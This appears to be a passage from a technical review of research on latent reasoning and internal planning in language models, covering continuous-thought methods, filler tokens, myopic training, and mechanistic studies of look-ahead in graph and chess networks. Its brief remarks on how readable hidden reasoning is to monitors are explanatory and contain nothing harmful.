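A theoretical result shows how that could work. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, study a network that receives a list of one-way links and has to determine which of two destinations it can reach from a starting node. Let $u_v$ be the vector for node $v$, and $V_i$ the set of nodes within $i$ links of the start. In their construction, the $i$-th thought is, up to scaling, a sum over that set:

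$$h^{(i)}\propto\sum_{v\in V_i}u_v,\qquad V_{i+1}=V_i\cup\{w:\ v\to w\ \text{for some}\ v\in V_i\}$$

The first layer gathers the two ends of each link at one position. The second layer finds every link whose starting point is already in the sum and adds its endpoint, so one thought extends all the paths at once. If the node vectors are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of $u_v$ with the thought is large when $v$ is in the set and close to zero otherwise. When Zhu and colleagues computed these products in trained models, nodes within $i$ links scored markedly higher, and the most recently reached nodes scored highest. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) and *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) analyse how training could produce this solution.

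The theory doesn't show that GPT-2 works this way after Coconut training, and experiments suggest it doesn't. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained Coconut versions of GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Removing every continuous thought lowered their ProsQA accuracy by at most one point. The researchers also converted the hidden states into word probabilities. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the final answer dominated throughout, even before the first continuous thought. In a model trained to reason in writing, the next category on the path dominated until the last step. The Coconut model had apparently found the answer while processing the question and then kept it through the continuous thoughts.

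Small transformers that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch behaved differently. Their thoughts gave substantial probability to both the correct next node and its wrong neighbours, as the theory predicts. Without the thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. When they fed blends of several tokens to Pythia-1B at successive points in its pretraining, its final-layer predictions gradually became less spread out.

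Besides lacking pretraining, the from-scratch models had a vocabulary of 40 symbols and were trained to name the $i$-th node on the path after $i$ thoughts, which gave them direct practice at moving through the graph. This training also makes the 13.8% figure harder to interpret. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%, so the model was probably naming nodes that weren't candidates. With no thoughts, its training may have led it to name a node near the start of the path. A comparison of network shapes fits the theory better, since a vector needs width to hold many nodes at once. Among models of about 15 million parameters, one with two wide layers scored 96.0%, and one with twelve narrow layers scored 72.4% and lost only 2.4 points without its thoughts.

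Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the original measurement on GPT-2 and added the pause-token model as a control. The pause-token model has no loop, but it showed the same apparent breadth-first pattern as Coconut. When they kept the loop but drew 30% of the training examples from other stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore depends on the order of training and isn't evidence that feeding vectors back produces search.

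Training data explain the high scores just as well. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained each model to answer directly, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. On both sets of logic puzzles, models trained with Coconut were exactly as accurate when they answered directly as when they used continuous thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) accept that the vectors can encode several possibilities, but they found pruning and compression instead of a structured search.

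### Arithmetic

On GSM8k, the vectors carry information that the model uses. Aswal and colleagues found that removing the continuous thoughts cut Coconut's GSM8k score from 35.7% to 7.7% but barely changed its ProsQA score (98.0% before, 97.8% after). They also used activation patching, running the model on a different question while inserting the thoughts from the original one. On GSM8k, this moved the output strongly towards the original answer. On ProsQA, it had almost no effect, but patching the positions of the question itself did affect the output.

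Dilgren and Wiegreffe show that these thoughts can contain the steps of a solution. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. When they converted the hidden states of a GPT-2 Coconut model into words, the two products (30 and 40) and their sum (70) appeared in order. They could find a complete valid solution for 93% of the problems the model answered correctly, if they also allowed numbers from the question. For comparison, they found solutions to other problems in at most 8% of cases. They also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed as the arithmetic required. In 67% of correct answers, every step passed all three such checks.

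They do not claim that the model relies on the steps they decoded, and the results from their three-way models are a reason for caution. On arithmetic too, answering directly was about as accurate as using Coconut's continuous thoughts, 0.3 points better on GPT-2 and 0.9 points worse on Llama-3.2-1B. Written steps were more accurate than the thoughts by 19 and 29 points, respectively. These figures are only differences, so mixed training may have improved the direct answers or weakened the latent ones. Either way, a model's failure when researchers remove its vectors does not show that vectors were the best use of its training. The 7.7% that Aswal and colleagues measured is well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so disruption probably caused part of the fall. Their model with the mixed-up stages improved without its thoughts, from 30.8% to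 39.1%, perhaps because it went back to writing out the steps.

Smaller interventions have smaller effects. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero in models from GPT-2 up to Qwen3-4B. This changed 10 to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8k in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% on a test of common sense. Fewer answers changed when the base model was stronger. Some thoughts mattered much more than others, and an early thought often influenced the last one directly rather than through those in between.

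### Dots in place of steps

Pause tokens add no loop, but on GSM8k, staged training scored slightly higher when they replaced the written steps than when nothing did. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) had already studied how meaningless tokens could help. They trained transformers on artificial problems, such as finding whether any three numbers in a list add up to a required total, and replaced the written working with a row of dots. With the dots, a model could solve problems it couldn't solve when it had to answer immediately.

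Each dot has its own hidden states, even though its text carries no information. Attention heads at one dot can gather one set of numbers from the question while heads at another dot gather a different set, and the answer position can then combine the results, all in a single pass through the layers. Dots therefore suit problems that divide into many independent checks. They don't help in the same way when each step needs the result of the previous one, because, unlike a written chain or a Coconut loop, they don't add further passes.

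To learn this, the models needed not only dots and answers but also worked solutions whose intermediate results could be computed independently of one another. When Pfau and colleagues instead mixed the dots with solutions in which each step depended on earlier results, the dots gave no improvement for inputs of length 12 and 14. At length 10, one model scored above 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

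A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong reported that filler tokens mostly didn't help the language models of the day, but that has since changed for large models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, with five worked examples containing filler in the prompt. On questions that require recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's score from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about letter positions, DeepSeek's score rose from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't use the question in its computation at earlier positions. The gains are modest and the tasks are short, but nobody had to train the models on special solutions first.

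### Codes for the next step or sentence

A continuous thought has no fixed meaning, but other methods train a model to produce a more clearly defined plan before it writes the text the plan governs. In 2023, Wang, Caccia and colleagues proposed that a model predict a planning token before each written reasoning step. The token is a discrete latent variable, chosen from a small set of codes, that represents the kind of step that should follow. The model still writes out its reasoning in words.

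Large Concept Models, which Barrault and colleagues introduced in 2024, plan in larger units. One network predicts a vector representing the whole next sentence, and a decoder turns the vector into words. As with the robot's text plans, the design ensures that the plan comes before the words and helps cause them. It does not determine how far ahead the model plans, since a vector for the next sentence need not contain information about the rest of the paragraph.

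### Larger models and newer methods

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reproduced Coconut's published GPT-2 scores to within a point, getting 34.2% on GSM8k, 99.9% on ProntoQA and 96.3% on ProsQA. But Coconut's advantage over direct answers on GSM8k shrinks as models grow. Hao and colleagues measured a gain of 17.6 points for GPT-2, 5.7 for Llama 3.2-3B (from 26.0% to 31.7%) and 1.4 for Llama 3-8B (from 42.2% to 43.6%). Size may not be the only cause, because the Llama models used one latent thought per step instead of GPT-2's two and were trained for less time. Hao and colleagues suggest that long pretraining on text makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors.

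Adding more thoughts doesn't seem to help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21, while its speed advantage fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by swapping continuous thoughts between questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% with each question's own thoughts and 61.0% with thoughts from other questions. Swapping written steps instead lowered its score from 62.8% to 43.4%. The researchers concluded that continuous thoughts are placeholders. That was clearly true on this exam, but the models had learned to use the thoughts on ProntoQA, whose puzzles have little in common with exam questions, and many of the exam questions test recall. The result is therefore weak evidence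 about what an 8-billion-parameter model could learn to do with continuous thoughts on harder problems.

CODI, a 2025 successor, does better on arithmetic. The same model learns to solve problems in writing and in vectors, and training pulls its hidden state at one key token in the latent version towards the corresponding state in the written version. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured 42.2% accuracy on GSM8k for CODI with GPT-2, slightly above the 41.6% for written reasoning. With Llama-3.2-1B, CODI reached 56.0%, against 59.4% for written reasoning and 30.1% for direct answers. In tests by Aswal and colleagues, removing the vectors cut the GPT-2 version's accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%, so the model does use them.

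CODI supervises its vectors more closely than Coconut does. Cui and colleagues found that closer supervision reduces shortcuts but also weakens the vectors' ability to hold several possibilities, which was their original appeal. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tries to avoid labelling intermediate steps. It coordinates the thoughts with a schedule of increasingly difficult problems, moving on when the model's answers are accurate enough. Its controls include the schedule without thoughts and the thoughts without a schedule. The early debate about ProsQA needed controls like these to separate the effects of the two.

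Researchers still disagree about how much the hidden vectors contribute to a model's reasoning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a causal study of chess, argues that what training stores in the weights matters more than the vectors. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that they can steer the output from early thoughts. The two positions are compatible if the vectors' effect depends on the task and the training method, as the contrast between ProsQA and GSM8k suggests.

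The readable intermediate results in Carmen's problem are encouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor such models. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this readability may come from the training, since both Coconut and CODI learn from human-readable solutions. If a model learned to reason in vectors during pretraining, with no written solutions to imitate, this kind of decoding might recover nothing.

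## Whether next-word training makes models prepare for later words

Researchers designed Coconut's training to make models reason in hidden vectors. Most language models begin with plain next-word training, which adjusts the weights to make each correct next token in human-written text more probable. This objective has no explicit term for planning, but it could still teach a model to prepare for later words, because reducing the error at one position also changes the model's computation at earlier positions.

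### How a later error reaches an earlier hidden state

Suppose again that a rhyme is due at position 17. If the model gives the right word too low a probability, training computes a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to reduce the error. An attention head at position 17 uses the hidden state at position 10, so the gradient passes back through that head into the calculation at position 10. Training then adjusts the weights to make the hidden state at position 10 more useful at position 17, even if this doesn't help predict the token at position 11.

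Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate this signal from the rest. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but let $\theta_i$ stand for their use at position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the expected error at position $j$. The gradient of the total error is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

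The terms with $j=i$ train the computation at position $i$ to predict the next token, while those with $j>i$ train it to reduce prediction errors at later positions.

Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help at a later position, even though it doesn't help at the current one. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful at later positions. Only pre-caching requires the terms with $j>i$.

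### Myopic training and the myopia gap

Wu and colleagues remove those terms to tell the two apart. In myopic training, attention heads still read earlier hidden states, but the gradient doesn't flow back through them to the calculation that produced them. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute anything there for the sake of later words.

Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no other weights would do better at the current position, averaged over positions, while the past stays fixed:

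$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The last argument is the weights used at position $i$, and the others are the weights used before it. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest error that any myopic model can reach and the lowest error that any model can reach:

$$\text{myopia gap}=\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}}\ell(\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta)\ \ge 0$$

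Wu and colleagues train one model each way and compare their errors on new text. They prove that myopic training leads to myopic weights under certain conditions, including a strongly convex error function. Real networks' error functions aren't strongly convex, so the measured difference in error is an estimate.

A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still pre-cache, losing some accuracy on the current token for an equal gain on later ones. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure the local myopia bonus, which is how much better than the ordinary model a new model could do on the current token if the ordinary model supplied all the past hidden states.

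### A task that needs preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task on which pre-caching should pay off. At each position, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1. It has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

With the switch off, the model repeats the current number. With the switch on, it has to add up $\sin(10x)$ for each of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can do this by computing $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer as each number arrives and adding ten stored results in the second. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output. A model that hasn't stored the sines has to compute all ten at once from the raw numbers, which is too much for one small layer.

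| How often the switch is on | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26, so the models learned very little from myopic training. Probes on the ordinary models found the sine of the current number after the first layer but not the sines of earlier numbers, as expected if the models used the two-step method. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because they were linear and $x$ has almost no linear correlation with $\sin(10x)$.

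The 1% row is the most informative. With the switch on so rarely, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, but the model still computed it. So next-token training can teach a transformer to prepare something it usually won't use.

### Ordinary text

On natural language, preparation made much less difference. Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training never rewarded a position for helping a later one. The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up little accuracy on the current token.

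These results favour breadcrumbs for small models, but they are averages over all tokens. If preparation helped with only one token in a hundred and reduced the error there by 5, it would add 0.05 to the gap. A model could plan every rhyme it writes without much effect on this measurement, since few tokens in ordinary text are rhymes.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture to multiply, and on four-digit by eight-digit problems the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. They then padded the numbers with zeros to test the filler-token effect that Pfau and colleagues had found with dots. When two five-digit numbers were each padded to ten digits, the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%, while the ordinary model's rose to 99%. Wu and colleagues think the ordinary model learned to use the extra positions for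 intermediate results. Myopic training doesn't reward this, because at those positions the model only has to predict another zero. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied hidden states by other methods in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They also found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that predictions draw mostly on recent computations.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and they called pre-caching non-negligible in the largest model. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar trend for latent planning in Qwen-3.

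The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result because Wu and colleagues had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training. Some pre-cached features may have survived the myopic fine-tuning, which would make the gap too small. But a larger model may also have had more pre-cached features for the fine-tuning to disrupt, in which case part of the gap would come from damage that longer training could repair.

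### Three sources of a feature

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study individual features instead of total error. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal next-token predictor wouldn't need it there, and they ask which part of the training signal produced it.

Their method takes one hidden state, at a chosen layer and position, and computes the gradient twice, once normally and once with the path through that state blocked. The difference is the part of the gradient that passed through the state. They call the portion from the error on the next token direct, and the portion from errors on later tokens pre-cached. They call the rest of the gradient shared. The shared part matters because all positions use the same weights. If the model learns to compute a feature because it is useful at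 position 40, it may also compute that feature at position 5, where it has no use.

To attribute a feature to parts of the training signal, Rofin and colleagues train a small model and fit a probe for the feature. They then repeat the training with the same starting weights and data order, measuring at each step how far each part of the signal moves the feature towards its final form.

One experiment tested for preparation in a model that learns legal moves in Othello, a board game. The model represents some squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the 95% interval for direct influence was −4.69 to 2.74, so it could easily have been zero. The interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching (preparation for later moves) and 2.93 to 9.91 for sharing (reuse of the same weights). Preparation seems to have contributed, but sharing probably contributed more. Without a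 separate category for sharing, it would be easy to mistake shared features for preparation. The experiment used a single training run.

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the error from 2.53 to 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, a far larger model. That doesn't fit the idea that pre-caching matters only at scale. However, the two studies also differ in their data, length of training and method of myopic training. Wu and colleagues stop the gradient at the earlier hidden states, so the model can still learn how to read them. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping it one step later, after the model has converted those states into the keys and values that attention heads use. The weights for that conversion can then learn only from a token's attention to itself. This restriction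 could account for some of the larger gap.

Grammatical features, such as parts of speech, came mostly from the direct signal, and probes found them about equally well in myopic models. A feature for a token's position in the story depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

### Scoring the features of Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma-2-2B Rofin and colleagues use a score that needs only the finished model. They take a sparse feature $w$ at the token where it is most active, set it to zero, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If $d_j$ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token $j$, the score is

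$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

where $i$ is the position of the change. The text itself stays the same, so the change can reach later predictions only through attention. A low score means that the feature matters mostly for the next token, and a high score that it matters mostly for later ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, $Q(w)$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, though only near the end of training.

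They scored 14,565 features from one layer. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, which makes sense because "An" mainly reveals the sound of the next word. A feature for class and method definitions in computer code scored about 13,700. Features for code, mathematics and text structure were more common than other features at both extremes. Scores in the thousands probably reflect a small denominator more than planning. If the next token is almost certain with or without a feature, as it often is in code, removing the feature barely changes that prediction and the ratio becomes very large.

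Rofin and colleagues then tested whether high-scoring features are the ones that make later words predictable. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from Gemma's hidden states, and measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the directions those maps relied on most. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, high-scoring features should have lined up best. But the correlation between score and alignment was negative at every distance, so features that mainly help predict the next token contributed more to predicting later ones. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

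The word "strong" seems slightly overstated. The maps are linear and trained to perform well on average across a large collection of text, so they could miss a planned word that appears in only a few contexts. A feature can also affect later text without identifying any particular word. For example, a model's representation of being inside a class definition will change its predictions for many lines, but a probe can't predict the fourth token ahead from that representation alone.

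Still, the result plausibly explains many successes at predicting future text from hidden states. Suppose a text has reached "The Eiffel". Representing the monument helps a model predict "Tower", and that representation also makes "Paris" more likely a few words later. A probe could then predict "Paris" from the hidden state, even though the model computed none of it for the purpose of predicting "Paris".

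### Breadcrumbs can still be plans

A model without pre-caching can still plan. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as the next token, so training reinforces that representation directly, with no signal from later positions. If the representation then also helps the model produce "accountant", it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, and a myopic model could learn it.

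Predicting one token can also involve looking ahead for a more general reason. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show that every next-token model corresponds exactly to a model that scores whole sequences. The correspondence is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, in which the value of a step includes a kind of weighted maximum over everything that can follow it. The correct probability of the next token therefore depends on the possible continuations, but a network may approximate that probability without representing any of them.

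In the carrot couplet, choosing "rabbit" at the end of the first line probably does little to help predict the first word of the second, so most of the training signal for choosing it that early has to come from later positions. Myopic training should therefore hinder this kind of planning much more than the kind in the accountant sentence.

Conversely, a model can pre-cache without planning. The model that stores sines has saved an intermediate result that it may need later, but it hasn't selected any future output.

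This matters for a safety proposal by Wu and colleagues, who suggest that myopic models might be easier to understand because everything they compute at a position helps predict the next token. That could be an advantage, but myopia wouldn't rule out latent planning, since a plan that shapes the next word also helps predict it.

### Models trained on their own outputs

All of these gradient experiments use next-token training on fixed sequences. Whatever the model computes at position 10, the token at position 11 stays the same, so training never shows the model the consequences of its own choices. Nor can experiments on 64-token sequences detect preparation over longer distances. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an entire answer $y$ and receives a reward $R(y)$. In its simplest form, the gradient is

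$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. The reward for the finished answer multiplies the term for every token, so training can make an early word more probable because of where it led. That signal goes through the text as well as the hidden states. Blocking gradients between positions wouldn't remove it, and the myopia gap as Wu and colleagues define it doesn't measure it.

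The evidence on models trained with reinforcement learning is indirect. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason in writing. In one task, the model decided whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. As it wrote out its count, the accuracy of a probe for the final answer stayed at chance until the last digit, then rose from 51% to 97%. The larger Qwen3-32B gave similar results. So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a model work out the answer early, even when the whole list is in the prompt. But models that had to answer without written steps did little better than guessing, so an early answer was never likely. Xu and colleagues also didn't run this probe on the 7-billion-parameter model before its reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show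 whether that training changed how far ahead it planned.

Nainani and colleagues expected instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen planning, because both reward more than the next token. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks. In one task, both versions planned towards the correct token, "2", but the base version also planned towards a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. This suggests that tuning helped the model choose between plans it could already form, though one example can't establish that. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

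Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows in theory that a standard method converges on correct paths for every start and goal seen in training, but that the model's outputs keep getting less varied even after it stops making errors on them. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a transformer from scratch on simple rewriting steps and then rewards it for reaching a goal, so every strategy can be classified exactly. Both studies concern the steps a model outputs. Repeating the second experiment with gradients blocked between positions, in one or both phases of training, would help show how much of any improvement comes from hidden preparation and how much from choosing better words.

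## Search in networks trained on graphs, puzzles and chess

Planning is easier to study in chess puzzles and graph path-finding than in ordinary text, because researchers can work out the correct plan in advance and then look for it in the network. These tasks have produced some of the strongest evidence that neural networks can plan internally, as well as a well-documented case in which next-token training fails to teach them to plan.

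These studies use "planning" to mean several abilities. A network looks ahead if it represents a later move and uses that representation to choose the current one. It searches if it also compares different sequences of moves. A chess network that considers only one line of play could therefore look ahead without searching. A network revises a plan if it forms one, detects a fault in it and switches to another.

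### A graph task with a misleading shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. They call this a path-star graph. The model receives the links in random order, the central node and the last node of one arm, and has to output the path between the two. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

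- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

Suppose the model has to find a path from node 4 to node 7. Three links leave node 4, and nothing about them shows which is right. But the only link into 7 comes from 2, and the only link into 2 comes from 8. So the easy method is to trace the path backward from the goal and then output it in reverse. The model has to finish tracing before it outputs 8, the first node after 4.

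Language models normally learn by teacher forcing. For each token of the answer, training shows the model the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model itself would have produced. If $q$ is the question, including the graph, and $r_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer, training maximises

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i\mid q,\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

In the example, the model already has 4 and 8 in its input when it has to predict 2, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 8. It can predict 7 from 2 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its coach. The shortcut works for every node except the one after the start, which is the only node that requires a plan.

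Once the model has learned the shortcut, the remaining node provides very little training signal. If the model traces the path backward internally and gets one step wrong, it will usually end at the wrong node, so training doesn't reward a nearly correct method. If the network could perform any of $|C|$ operations at each of $l$ steps, there would be $|C|^l$ combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that this estimate depends on assumptions. For example, solving path-star takes the same operation at every step, so a network biased towards repetition would have far fewer combinations to try.

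To remove the shortcut, they replaced the revealed answer tokens with identical dummy tokens $\delta$, so that the model had to predict every node from the question alone:

$$\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i\mid q,\,\delta,\dots,\delta)$$

They also tried ordinary teacher forcing with the answer written backward, from goal to start. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model that they fine-tuned on 200,000 graphs. Path lengths count the start node.

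| Arms | Nodes in each path | Guessing an arm | Teacher forcing | Dummy tokens | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With teacher forcing, the model did no better than guessing, but it learned the shortcut almost perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start, it followed that arm to its end more than 99% of the time on all but the 20-arm graphs, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

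The successes with dummy tokens are good evidence of internal look-ahead. At the first answer position the model can read only the question, so it has to trace the arm within its layers. During training, accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as it would if the model learned to work backward from the goal. But the method is unreliable. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded only with two arms and five nodes, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, never succeeded.

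The shortcut lets the model predict the intermediate nodes without learning to trace the path, which those nodes could otherwise have taught it. The shortcut doesn't seem to damage the model's ability to learn the first node, because GPT-2 Large did just as badly when it had to predict that node alone and the shortcut was unavailable.

Frydenlund reproduced the failure and found that the order of the input also matters. When he put the question before the graph and kept each arm's links together and in order, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five, but none succeeded when the links were shuffled. The successful models may not have traced a path, because with the arms intact, the first node always appears a fixed number of tokens before the goal, and a model could simply copy the token at that distance.

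Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, had limited success under the original conditions. Their transformers had 1.6 million parameters, were each trained on graphs of a single depth, and had to name only the first node. They learned arms with three nodes after the start but failed at four, and adding layers or attention heads didn't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only arms with at least four nodes after the start, so the two results for small models are compatible.

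Xu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when the training data mixed shallow problems with deeper ones. Each extra step repeats the same operation, so a model can learn it on short paths and then extend it. The three-step limit therefore reflects what models learn in training, since a small transformer can carry out much longer traces.

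### Tracing a path backward through the layers

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) show how a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters can find the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two branches at each node. After training on 150,000 trees, the model found the exact path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

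It works by backward chaining, starting at the goal and repeatedly finding the node before it. The first layer stores both ends of each link at one position and copies the goal to the position where the model has to answer. Each later layer can then move one step up the tree. In Frydenlund's graph, layer 2 would find that 2 leads to 7, and layer 3 that 8 leads to 2. Because the first layer is used for preparation, the six-layer model can trace at most five steps this way.

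Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If layer 3 only records the node two steps above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. They swapped outputs on this basis and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

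Here $L$ is the error of the altered model, of uniform guessing or of the original model. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five steps. This is a stronger test than showing that a hidden state matters, because it also checks what the state represents.

For longer paths, the model traces other parts of the tree in parallel. It stores these fragments at positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas, and then joins them to the path from the goal. Patching those positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths. When this isn't enough, the model uses a heuristic, favouring children of the current node that have children of their own.

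These experiments show look-ahead in the relevant sense, because the goal determines the next step through a chain of intermediate nodes that researchers can identify. They don't show networks comparing alternatives, because backward chaining in a tree has only one path up from each node.

The model learned this with ordinary next-token training, which had failed on path-star graphs. This probably worked because its trees branch repeatedly and vary in depth. The previous node often has two possible continuations, and near the goal the model can choose between them with a very short backward trace. Predicting the later tokens of a path would then train the model to trace backward instead of letting it use a shortcut. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the results from mixed depths. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning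 via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from goal to root before giving the answer. The extra text takes the place of extra layers.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program for trying out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million parameters and one token position for each of the 64 squares, and it chooses a move in a single forward pass.

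The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move based on the rook move that follows, the information it stores for h4 should affect its choice.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They took the replacement states from boards with a small change that affected the strong network's choice of move but barely affected the weaker one's. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the current move,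 lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the current one. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head. They then stopped information about the later move from leaving its square through heads that follow the moves of the relevant piece. If the later move put a rook on h4, for example, this hid the consequences of having a rook there but not the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test.

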